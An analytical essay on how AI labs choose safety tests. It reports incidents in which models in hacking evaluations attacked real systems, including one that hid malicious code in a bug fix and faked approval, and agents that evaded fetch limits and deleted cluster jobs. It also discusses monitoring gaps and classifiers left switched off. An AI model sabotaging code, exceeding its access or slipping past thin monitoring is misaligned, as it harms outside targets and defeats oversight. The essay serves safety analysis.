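AISI had a similar problem that same month, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the cybersecurity side of that report, states that AISI ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real targets, for a total of 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as if somebody had approved the change.

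Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while ten in 122 is about 8%. Most of Anthropic's models presumably never found the open connection, so the lower rate gives little reassurance about what a model does once it finds a way out.

Both companies had tested hacking ability heavily, and Anthropic had already seen the behaviour that it now blames. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which earlier system cards had described. Anthropic lacked a second barrier. It had relied largely on the settings of the test environment, and a big security drive that began in April had left out evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

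Since then, Anthropic has built a classifier that watches its internal tests in real time. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside testers who use pre-release models without the usual cyber safeguards to follow new rules:

- Confirm that the environment is sealed before each evaluation begins.
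- Have the model try to escape under close supervision.
- Check that every challenge is solvable, because agents that get stuck look for other ways to finish.
- Phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may be false.

OpenAI's response included the planted-prize test described earlier.

### Biology classifiers that weren't running

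Anthropic's classifiers missed 133 million exchanges on its contractor platforms because of a setting meant only for internal use. The Next Web reports that the setting also stopped the system from logging anything the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even an amateur seeking a known weapon. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

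Anthropic had tested these classifiers more thoroughly than almost any other safeguard. Its bug bounties showed how hard they were to beat where they were running, but it had not done the much simpler test of whether they were running everywhere people could reach a model.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 in full. They also read 30 of the red-teaming conversations, chosen at random.

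Staff read only 30 of the 378 conversations. If someone had taken a red-teaming job to get help with a weapon, their conversation would have been among the 378, and if there was just one, staff had only about an 8% chance of picking it. The automated search may have given other clues, and there is no evidence that such a person existed, but reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with what was at stake.

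Even Anthropic's new automated attacker wouldn't reveal another platform where the classifier is off, but a daily test message would. Anthropic could send a harmless message designed to trigger the classifier through every route people use to reach its models, and check that something blocked it. It would have to check the replies rather than the logs, because in this case the logs were off too. With 40 routes, say, this would take 40 messages a day, and it would probably have exposed the problem in May 2025.

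### Which approach would have listed what

The verdicts below assume that a competent team applied each approach to the evidence available before the failure.

| Failure | Severity times likelihood | Worst-case testing | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Probably | No | No |
| Users in mental distress | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Hacking tests reaching real systems | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
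| Biology classifiers not running | Doubtful | Probably | No |

Thresholds do badly at catching sycophancy and distress because neither failure needed a new ability. A model can flatter someone without being more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category that same month, but even keeping it might not have helped, since it was about changing people's minds and a sycophantic model agrees with what they already think.

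Worst-case testing might not have caught the failures involving users in distress, because the result depends on what the team compares. If it compares whole categories, one person's death will always rank below a pandemic, and self-harm may never be tested. If it has already decided to test self-harm, the worst case is a very vulnerable user in a very long conversation, which is the test that was missing.

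The hacking incidents are harder to judge by expected harm because, before July, nobody had a good estimate of how often a test would reach a real system. Over 141,006 runs, a rate of one in a million would predict 0.14 incidents, too few to justify much work, while a rate of one in 10,000 would predict 14. A team could have defended either rate, so the ranking depends on a number that was largely a guess.

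A threshold could have caught the hacking incidents, but only if it had been set low and applied to test environments. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release until it had safeguards ready, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. That protected the public from people misusing the model, but not from break-ins during the model's own tests. The break-ins used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, so a threshold set at world-class hacking would have been too high to catch Opus 4.7.

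Worst-case testing would clearly have caught this, because the team would assume that the model will use everything it can reach, then ask what happens if the environment leaks. That scenario was plausible in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic was worried enough about autonomous agents to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But worst-case testing also helped to cause the incidents. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards because testers wanted to see their full abilities, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. A team that tests this way also needs to plan for its test environment to fail.

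Ranking by expected harm might or might not have caught the failure involving the biology classifiers. Suppose 100 million people use the public product and one in a million of them wants to build a weapon. If the classifiers stop 99 of those 100 people, one gets through. At the same rate, 50,000 contractors would include 0.05 such people, so the contractor platforms look about a twentieth as dangerous. But attackers can choose which route to use, and if two of the 100 got themselves hired as contractors, the contractor platforms would become the bigger danger.

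That is also why worst-case testing is rated only "probably". A team would have asked who else had access if it pictured an attacker looking for the easiest way in, but if it pictured one typing clever prompts, it would have spent its time on jailbreaks, as Anthropic largely did.

The threshold worked well for its intended purpose. Anthropic introduced the classifiers because of its precautionary decision about Opus 4, but that decision had no bearing on whether someone had left them off.

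### Failures of choice and failures of execution

Better ranking can fix only failures of choice, where nobody tested for the problem. It can't fix failures of execution, where a team tested for the problem or guarded against it, but did so badly.

The sycophancy failure was mostly about the choice of what to test, because OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. But testers also warned OpenAI, which overruled them. The failure to protect people in distress had more mixed causes. OpenAI was right to test for suicide risk, but its method could miss what happens over hundreds of messages, and it didn't test for emotional reliance.

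The hacking incidents were mainly a failure of execution. Hacking was already on everybody's list of behaviours to test, and the incidents happened because the companies were testing it. OpenAI's environment had an unknown flaw, which is much more excusable than an open internet connection. The biology gap was also a failure of execution, though leaving the contractor platforms out of February's risk assessment was a choice that probably delayed the gap's discovery.

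So in two of the four cases, a perfect list of harms would still have left the failure in place. A team that spends all 100 of its hours on the right categories and none on checking its equipment is using its time badly. Verification also costs little compared with expert trials. If there's a 5% chance that a safeguard is switched off somewhere, an hour spent checking is likely to be worth more than the hundredth hour spent attacking it.

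### What a list of incidents leaves out

When testing prevents a catastrophe, there is no incident to record, so these cases don't show that teams should worry more about flattery and misconfigured software and less about pandemics.

Harm A, the earlier example that could kill a million people, has an average yearly probability of about 0.00215%. Even without testing, there's a 99.98% chance that it doesn't happen in ten years. Its expected toll over that period is 215 deaths, slightly more than the 200 people Harm B would kill, but the record would almost certainly show no deaths from A. The record would look almost identical if testing had removed the danger from A, so nobody could use it to tell whether the testing was worth the money.

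The four cases are also a biased sample because they include only failures that somebody noticed and a company then disclosed. Two of them come largely from Anthropic's own reports. A company that looks less carefully or publishes less would appear safer. Even Anthropic's disclosures have gaps. In a September letter, the Office of US Representative Casar (2026) complained that the company hadn't said how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers.

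Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's testers rightly felt that something was slightly off, but testers may feel that way about plenty of harmless updates. Suppose one update in 20 is seriously flawed, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed ones and 30% of the good ones. Cancelling every launch that made testers uneasy would then block about seven good updates for each flawed one.

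Instead of launching, OpenAI would have done better to ask the uneasy testers for examples and spend a day or two turning them into a test. A vague warning is a strong reason to focus the next few hours of testing on the behaviour in question, though it doesn't justify cancelling an update.

### How monitoring changes the next round of tests

Monitoring after release can reveal harms a team left off its list. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. These areas include surveillance, fraud and influence operations, which are not among the four threat models in the company's policy. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

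Its newest monitoring method is self-assessment, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

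With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, which can still create a lot of work when most conversations are harmless. If the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 of a million conversations, 100 of them as high priority, self-assessment would catch 780 of the 1,000 and 94 of the 100. It would also flag about 9,990 harmless conversations, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers would need the urgency scores to find the high-priority cases.

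The more important result for choosing tests is that, since June, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Zhang and colleagues also used it to improve other classifiers. Because Claude names the kind of harm, a team can group the flags and compare them with its existing tests. If a month's flags included 200 confirmed cases of fraud, 90 of malware and 10 of something that no test covers, the 10 might deserve the next new test, because the team can already measure the other 290.

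The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harms that both miss. A model that judges its own conversations may also miss the same problems it missed during them. If a user convinced it that a harmful request was legitimate, it may still classify the request as legitimate when it assesses the conversation. A sycophantic model might not flag responses in which it told users what they wanted to hear.

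Real conversations can also help correct a test whose examples are too clear-cut. When Anthropic tried out a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, its artificial test data contained clearly harmful and clearly harmless conversations. Real ones were more ambiguous, and the classifier flagged some that turned out to be harmless. Adding similar conversations to the test set would give a better estimate of how many innocent users the next version will block.

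Monitoring of tests and internal use can suggest new behaviour evaluations in the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts a further batch of incidents, disclosed in October, into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. The impact was minimal, but each group is specific enough to turn into a simulated test for the next model.

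None of this works on activity that nobody monitors. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the hacking incidents behind the company's higher risk rating happened in a type of traffic of which its monitor sampled only 0.2%. At that rate, there is about a 45% chance that the monitor samples at least one request from a run of 300, and that request may look innocent. In another case, an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster while working for an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging. People found out because the jobs had disappeared.

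Mowshowitz (thezvi) similarly objects to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch a badly misbehaving model, since the company didn't notice the break-ins during its hacking tests until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring, so the objection is weaker than it was in July, but monitoring needs red-teaming as much as any other safeguard. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

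Monitoring also leads teams to focus their tests on harms that are common enough to show up. If a team assigned all its hours according to last month's flags, fraud would get most of the hours and engineered pandemics might get none. It would be safer to use the flags to allocate the hours set aside for everyday misuse, and to reserve separate hours for disasters that may never appear in the logs.
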